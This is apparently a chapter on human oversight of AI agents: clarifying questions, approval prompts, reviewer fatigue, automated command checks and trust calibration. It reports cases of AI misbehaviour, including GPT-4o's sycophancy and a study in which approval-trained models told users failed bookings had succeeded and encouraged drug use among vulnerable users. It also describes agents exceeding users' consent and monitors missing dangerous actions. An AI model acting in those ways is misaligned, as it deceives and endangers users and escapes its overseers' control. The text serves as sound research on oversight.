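*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which several language models browse the web, write code and handle files for a user, who can edit their plan and answer questions. The researchers tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and the use of tools. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, and 51.9% when another language model simulated the user and had a human-written plan for each task. It asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each of those tasks.

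The simulated user did more than answer questions. It also commented on the plan before work began, and in the 18% of tasks where the system produced no final answer, it gave one instead. If most of those answers were right, they account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The simulated user also had a written solution, and a real user who had one would have little reason to use an agent. In a second test, the simulated user had no written solution but ran on a stronger model than the agents did, and the success rate was 42.6%. A developer could get at least some of the gain in that test by giving the agents the stronger model.

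More recent benchmarks deliberately withhold information from the agent. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when the user's goal is unclear, answers to the agent's questions would raise its success rate by about 15 percentage points but require more computation. Agents did worse when a goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but the estimated benefit of clarification more than made up the difference. When a constraint such as a spending limit was missing, agents did 33.6 points worse than when it was ambiguous, even after clarification. This is probably because an agent can tell when it doesn't know what to do, but nothing prompts it to ask about a limit that nobody mentioned.

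*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. Each task appeared once in the benchmark's own careful wording and four times in the words of simulated users with different backgrounds. The agent could ask up to five questions per task. The table gives the average share of requirements met and the users' satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

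| Who made the request | Requirements met | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own wording | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Experts in the field | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Busy mid-level managers | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 41.4% | 3.42 |
| Retired people | 40.2% | 3.10 |

The agents rarely recovered the loss by asking questions. They asked 609, fewer than one for every four requests from these users, and only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out. Neither making GPT-6 Astra ask a question nor showing it the user's profile recovered the loss. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had attempted what the user asked for but got it wrong, which no question about missing details would fix. Another 11.2% were not really failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step and the automatic check required that step.

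The simulated users were language models, and real people may word their requests more or less clearly. But the results make it doubtful that current agents would serve people much better if they just asked more questions. A question also has to be about something that affects the outcome and that the user can answer, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out for coding agents.

Developers can train agents to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents programming and database tasks with three to five missing facts each, which they discover only as they work. It scores their questions by combining precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps they ask about:

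score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.33. An agent that asks four questions and covers three gaps scores 0.75. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on this score improved both the agents' questions and the share of tasks they completed. The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI would probably welcome this change, since several wanted more questions about vague requests and two preferred to get them all at once.

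### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' satisfaction does not always match whether the task was completed. In *PersonaCUABench*, users gave the top rating to only 62.7% of their fully completed requests, and some were fully satisfied with runs that failed the automatic check. This mismatch matters more when a developer uses users' approval as a reward.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

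OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

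To see how this can happen, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It also did well in a small trial with users, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that comes from pursuing high ratings. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

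Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an additional trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

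The company wrote this account itself, within a week of the withdrawal. The account leaves out how much weight the new signal had and how the model would have behaved without it, so user approval may have been only one of several causes.

### Training on nothing but approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024). They took a small language model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds with new conversations each time. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

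In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when it supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, so it learned to encourage those users.

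At first all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%. The model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 2% of that would be ten million people.

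Average ratings would barely reveal such a problem. If approval among the vulnerable 2% rose from 50% to 100% and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and the new version would look slightly better. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as it had before training.

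The researchers tried two obvious remedies, with disappointing results. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the published tests, which made the fault harder to find. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the error and began talking users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

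The experiment is limited because language models played all the users and the researchers chose situations in which they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded. It shows what training on approval can produce if some users reward the wrong things, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. The GPT-4o update came five months later and was much milder, as one would expect when approval is one signal among many. But it showed that real users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that a company with a large testing programme can miss the result.

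In the booking example, a program can compare the model's reply with the booking tool's record and penalise a false claim, whatever the user thought of it. Where no such record exists, as in a conversation about drugs, a developer can use ratings to choose which conversations trained reviewers should read, and base the reward on the reviewers' judgement rather than on the ratings. The reviewers should also read some conversations with a thumbs-up, because a user who wrongly believes that a flight is booked has no reason to complain.

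## Approving a deployed agent's actions

With an approval prompt, a person judges an agent's action before it happens, whereas a user's thumbs-down reaches the developer afterwards. The agent proposes an action, the software pauses, and the action goes ahead only if the person allows it. In Saunders and colleagues' study, a supervisor blocked actions in much the same way during training, but someone who approves a deployed agent's actions usually has other work to do.

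Coding agents rely heavily on approval prompts because these agents act through shell commands, text instructions that can run a program, delete a file or send data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and search files without asking. In its manual mode, it asks before running most commands or changing a file, and users can write rules that allow some commands to run without approval.

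### Why people miss the dangerous prompt

If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a developer answers 100 prompts a day, a dangerous command turns up about once every ten working days. "Allow" is the right answer to every other prompt, so the developer gets almost no practice in refusing.

Each prompt also interrupts the developer, who has to stop and recall what the agent was doing to judge the request properly, but can click "allow" in a second. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

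Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may not be able to tell that the action is dangerous. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The prompt is the same in any project, but in one the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another, whose build instructions differ, it deletes the source code and its entire history.

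*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. Fewer prompts would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the general problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, long before AI agents. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that are too hard to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

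Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not reliably help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have the same weakness, because people can approve an action without thinking about it.

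Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one, and has to step in just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator may also not know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later operators would not have.

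If a company automates a decision because a computer makes it better than a person, the person can't check it in real time and can only say whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A developer comes close to this position when an agent writes code faster than anyone can read it, though a developer reading a simple command is not quite in it. In the developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

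Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. The most successful automation may need the largest training budget, because its operators get the least practice on the job.

### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

A trial in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how well people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command did not run even if they did.

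Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a language model judges the agent's actions instead of the user. The testers' catch rate, the share of dangerous commands they stopped, was 13.6% (143 of 1,053). Auto mode's was 89% (937 of 1,053). The published counts also show how much the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
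| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that has a person review this kind of command after an automated check approves it may therefore gain very little protection.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are likely causes of the decline. However, Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster. Even early in a session, before they had much time to tire, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

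The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer with a real database at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how an engineer would do on their own systems, but these differences would not easily reverse the gap of 75 percentage points.

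In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's action prompts. This rate could be consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a danger in one.

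### What the automated check gets wrong

A catch rate means little without knowing how often the check blocks harmless actions, since a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives this false-block rate as 0.4%, or about 40 of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's own employees.

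Fixed rules first allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. A language model then gives a quick yes or no on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt. This first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In a second pass, the model reasons about the actions it flagged, which reduced that to 0.4%. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

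The second pass also releases some dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first pass missed 6.6%, and the full check missed 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

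False blocks do little harm because the agent is told why it was blocked and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

Outside tests were less favourable. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the judge, so their results apply more to the design than to Anthropic's product. On 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% without any approval. Neither a language model nor a person can see harm hidden inside a program by reading only the command that calls it. On 102 tasks with harm hidden this way, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval.

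Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who actually examine every action. The August announcement still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Harm in real sessions

The August announcement also compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

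Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached that level or higher in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 60 of them contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.

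Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The result agrees with the trial but would not be convincing on its own.

Under manual approval, users also often let actions run without reviewing them. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Without an automated check, many users would realistically have no check at all.

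### Measurements of fatigue since 2025

The trial followed people through a single session, while *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers seven months of 2025, using 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people on public software projects. Each person had reviewed at least ten proposed changes.

Reviewers approved 27.9% of agent-written changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. The rise was smaller when each person's earlier reviews were compared with their later ones, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

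The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be sensible. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They think habituation, where people respond less to something the more often they see it, is more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments, so although scrutiny fell, the study doesn't show that it fell too far.

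In a survey of developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as accessing the internet or reading secret files, without close review. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more.

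The survey responses are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar command can be reasonable. Half of the respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but also that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely mentally demanding.

Evidence from other occupations is broader but less specific. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little, according to Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools*. The survey can't show whether the oversight or the fatigue came first, and it covers AI tools in general. None of these three studies measured whether tired people missed dangerous actions more often, so the trial remains the most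 direct evidence.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and judge the risk of each step. As users delegate more, they lose the attention and expertise needed to judge those risks. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals can reward agents for being easy to approve.

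They propose remedies of six kinds, including these:

| Kind of remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation | Leaning towards the agent's answer |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Too many separate prompts |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Unnoticed loss of attention |
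| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Fading skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks | Tiredness |
| Role design | Nobody approves work that they benefit from, and the employer drops output targets that discourage scrutiny | Pressure to approve |

Mitchell and colleagues do not test this programme, and they acknowledge some of its drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that slow them down. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. Planted errors also conflict with Bainbridge's warning that artificially increasing a computer's failures would destroy the operator's trust in it. An employer can reduce this problem by telling reviewers that some prompts are tests.

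The Claude Code trial gives some idea of which remedies have most to gain. Breaks and rotation could at best restore people to the catch rate they had when fresh, which was only about 17%. Changing what reviewers see, and how often someone asks them, has more room to help. (Operators who train robots by joystick tire as well, but rest may help them more, since they start out able to do the task.)

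Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. Adaptation can also be a problem, since the code reviewers adapted by approving more and commenting less. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will help solve the problem, but argue that users rarely study such material closely and that no interface can prevent exhaustion or make up for missing expertise.

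The evidence that supervisors suffer a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence that they miss dangers. Much of it comes from studies of other kinds of automation, or of people who use AI to write and think, rather than from studies that follow an agent's supervisors over several years. The paper also treats automated checks mainly as a supplement, for properties that can be checked without judgement. But auto mode does make judgements, and it judged clearly dangerous commands far better than the testers did. In such cases, an employer has to ask whether a person should review the action at all before asking how to support that person.

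### Choosing what to ask people about

A team can have a person approve every action, but it can also have people approve a plan, set limits before work starts, review the results afterwards, or decide only on irreversible steps.

| Design | What the person judges | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One command at a time | Short tasks with few prompts and high stakes | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |
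| Approve a plan | What the agent intends to do | The main risk is a misunderstood task | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Set limits in advance | Which actions to allow or forbid | Dangerous actions are easy to name | A broad rule can allow almost anything |
| Review afterwards | The finished changes | The team can undo mistakes | Nobody can recall a leaked password |
| Approve irreversible steps | A few consequential actions | The software can recognise such steps | A routine command can conceal one |

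Plan approval suits the faults that people tend to notice. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky command. Approval can also let people correct or complete an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that can hand an action back to a person, who changes its details or adds missing information before it runs.

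Limits on an agent's actions don't depend on a reviewer staying alert, but they must be written carefully. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode therefore ignores such rules. Outright bans are safer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

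Asking for human approval only before irreversible actions makes each prompt more likely to involve a dangerous one. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, a person who reviews them all sees one dangerous action per 1,000 prompts. If all 10 are among 200 actions that the agent can't undo, reviewing only those 200 raises the rate to one in 20.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the cost of asking too often. The imaginary reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

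r = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)

but never less than 0.2. With C at 25, the chance is 0.6 after 45 reviews and reaches its minimum after 65. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the system asked about everything. When it asked about the riskiest 64% and let the rest run, 42% got through. Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it is no evidence about real people. It does show that sending a person more questions can make a system less safe even when every question is about a possible danger.

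Companies that use auto mode still have people approve some actions. An engineer at Nuro personally checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. At Gusto, a payroll software company, one engineer goes back to checking each command when working on production systems. Vorwerck presents these as customer success stories, so they don't show that the practice prevents accidents.

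The software also has to recognise an irreversible step, which is hard with a command like "make clean && make". Wu, Chen and colleagues address this by running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no internet access. A language model then reads a short report of what the command did and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. This stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the tasks with hidden harm and blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical harmless tasks. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. The researchers did not test the reports on human reviewers, but "this will delete your source code" should be easier to judge than the command itself.

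A sensible setup for a coding agent forbids the few actions that are never acceptable, has the user approve a plan, and leaves routine commands to an automated check. The user then decides only on steps the team can't undo, with a preview of their effects, and someone reviews the other steps later. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so many teams would first need to start keeping a record.

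The forestry robot can undo far fewer of its actions. It can turn back from a wrong path but can't restore a young tree it has driven over, so more of the protection has to come from limits its developers set beforehand.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

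- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. It has one stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

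These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

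## Users who trust an agent too little or too much

Article 14 warns of people who rely on a system too much. People can also rely on a system too little, which wastes a good agent. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the first problem misuse and the second disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

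### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behavior, which doesn't always match their trust. For instance, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

Calibrated trust matches the system's abilities. Overtrust exceeds them and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. Trust should also vary with the function and the situation, so getting the average level right is not enough. If Retzlaff and colleagues' forestry robot drives well but often confuses two species of tree, its operator should let it drive but check its species labels. If it drives badly in snow, the operator should trust its driving less then.

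Suppose the robot reaches 100 forks, each with one passable path, and picks the right path 90 times. The operator, judging independently, would be right 70% of the time and overrides the robot whenever the two disagree.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right (90 forks) | 63 good decisions go ahead | 27 good decisions are lost (disuse) |
| Robot wrong (10 forks) | 3 errors go through (misuse) | 7 errors are corrected |

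The robot makes ten errors in 100 decisions. The operator corrects seven of them but also discards 27 good decisions, so together they choose correctly 70 times. Accepting every decision would give 90 correct choices. To do better than 90, the operator has to know where the robot is weak and override it mainly there.

How much people say they trust automation may not predict how they will use it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. If a trusting attitude simply meant less checking, one would expect the high scorers to detect fewer failures.

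### Abandoning a forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on disuse. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted, from application data, how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

Before the main task, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw the correct answers. A second group saw the model's predictions and the answers, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth saw nothing. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten further students. The model was the better choice: its predictions were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants' own.

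People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own results. The researchers found the same pattern in three more experiments. In two of these, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the other, participants chose between the model and another person, so the effect isn't just due to pride in one's own judgement. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Among these people, the drop in use was still statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

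Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who saw no results and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 among those who saw no results and 2.47 among those who saw their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

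Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was still too high, and expected to get only about nine right themselves. Seeing the model's errors made people's expectations more realistic, but it also led them to make worse choices. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

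### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. They asked 288 people to predict 20 school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

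The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose to use the model. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its predictions. The share was 71% with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2. Participants allowed 10 percentiles moved the predictions by only 5 on average.

Accuracy improved mainly because more people used the model, so the adjustments may not have helped. Larger changes could cancel the gain. When participants in an airline experiment could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked, 77% chose the model, but the group as a whole was no more accurate than the group offered a fixed model.

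A developer could apply this to the forestry robot by letting the operator shift a planned route slightly within safe limits. It would be a poor idea for the plug-inserting arm, which needs millimetre precision. It is also less useful when users already rely on the agent, because making adjustments then takes effort without leading them to use the agent more.

### People who prefer the algorithm

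Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured its influence as

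weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 152 would score 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. The average score was also 0.45 when the advice came from the algorithm, and 0.30 when the same advice came from people.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. The preference for algorithms weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, because people tend to give too little weight to anyone's advice when they have an opinion of their own. It was also weaker among professionals who make forecasts regularly, and their reluctance made them less accurate. This is a reason for concern when an experienced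 operator supervises an agent.

Two reviews from 2025 also found that people's attitudes to AI depend on the circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the setting and was changing rapidly. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than a person and felt that the task did not need personal treatment. This preference was stronger for physical robots than for software. Users may therefore trust a forestry robot readily at first, then lose too much of that trust after its first visible mistake.

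### What changes when the agent has learned its behaviour

The models in Dietvorst's experiments stayed the same, but a deployed agent may receive a new policy, which makes some of its users' experience outdated. Suppose the first version of the forestry robot gets stuck in snow but crosses streams safely, and an update reverses this, perhaps without changing the robot's overall success rate. An operator who learned to trust the old version correctly will now override the robot needlessly in snow and leave it alone at streams, where it needs help.

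Users can't be expected to discover such changes by themselves, since participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* often missed harmful updates even when they saw both policies. An update notice should therefore list the situations in which the agent has become better or worse, and the operator may need to watch the agent closely again for a while.

Learned strategies can also look wrong when they are right. Retzlaff and colleagues note that reinforcement learning sometimes produces unexpected solutions that differ greatly from a person's approach. If the robot takes a long detour around ground that looks firm, it may have learned that such ground gives way, or it may have learned a useless habit. An operator who overrides every unfamiliar choice will never find out which it was. When a mistake would do little harm, it is worth letting the robot finish and checking the result.

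An agent can make errors that people don't expect. If it learned to identify spruces by their tags, it will not recognise an untagged spruce that a forester would. Its success on difficult trees is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on easy ones. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated the statistical model better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes. That was reasonable for a formula applied to familiar data, but it is unsafe to assume the same of a learned policy in new conditions.

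People also tend to assume that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven experiments that this belief contributes to algorithm aversion, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn reduces it. A developer should make this claim only if it is true of the agent in use. A policy that is frozen after training will repeat its mistakes unless someone retrains it.

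Some experiments with reinforcement learning agents have measured reliance directly. The HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people choose between agents but didn't always make them more confident, so a questionnaire about confidence alone would have missed part of the benefit.

### Remedies for a deployed agent

Retzlaff and colleagues suggest several ways to build users' trust in a deployed agent, but they support these suggestions mainly with examples of existing designs. Evidence that each one improves reliance must therefore come largely from other sources.

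Letting users correct the agent has the strongest evidence behind it, because Dietvorst's experiments measured what people chose when money depended on the choice. It also takes regular effort, since participants who used the adjustable model still entered a forecast for every student. Similarly, an operator who can correct every route has to check each one, unless the robot drives on when nobody objects.

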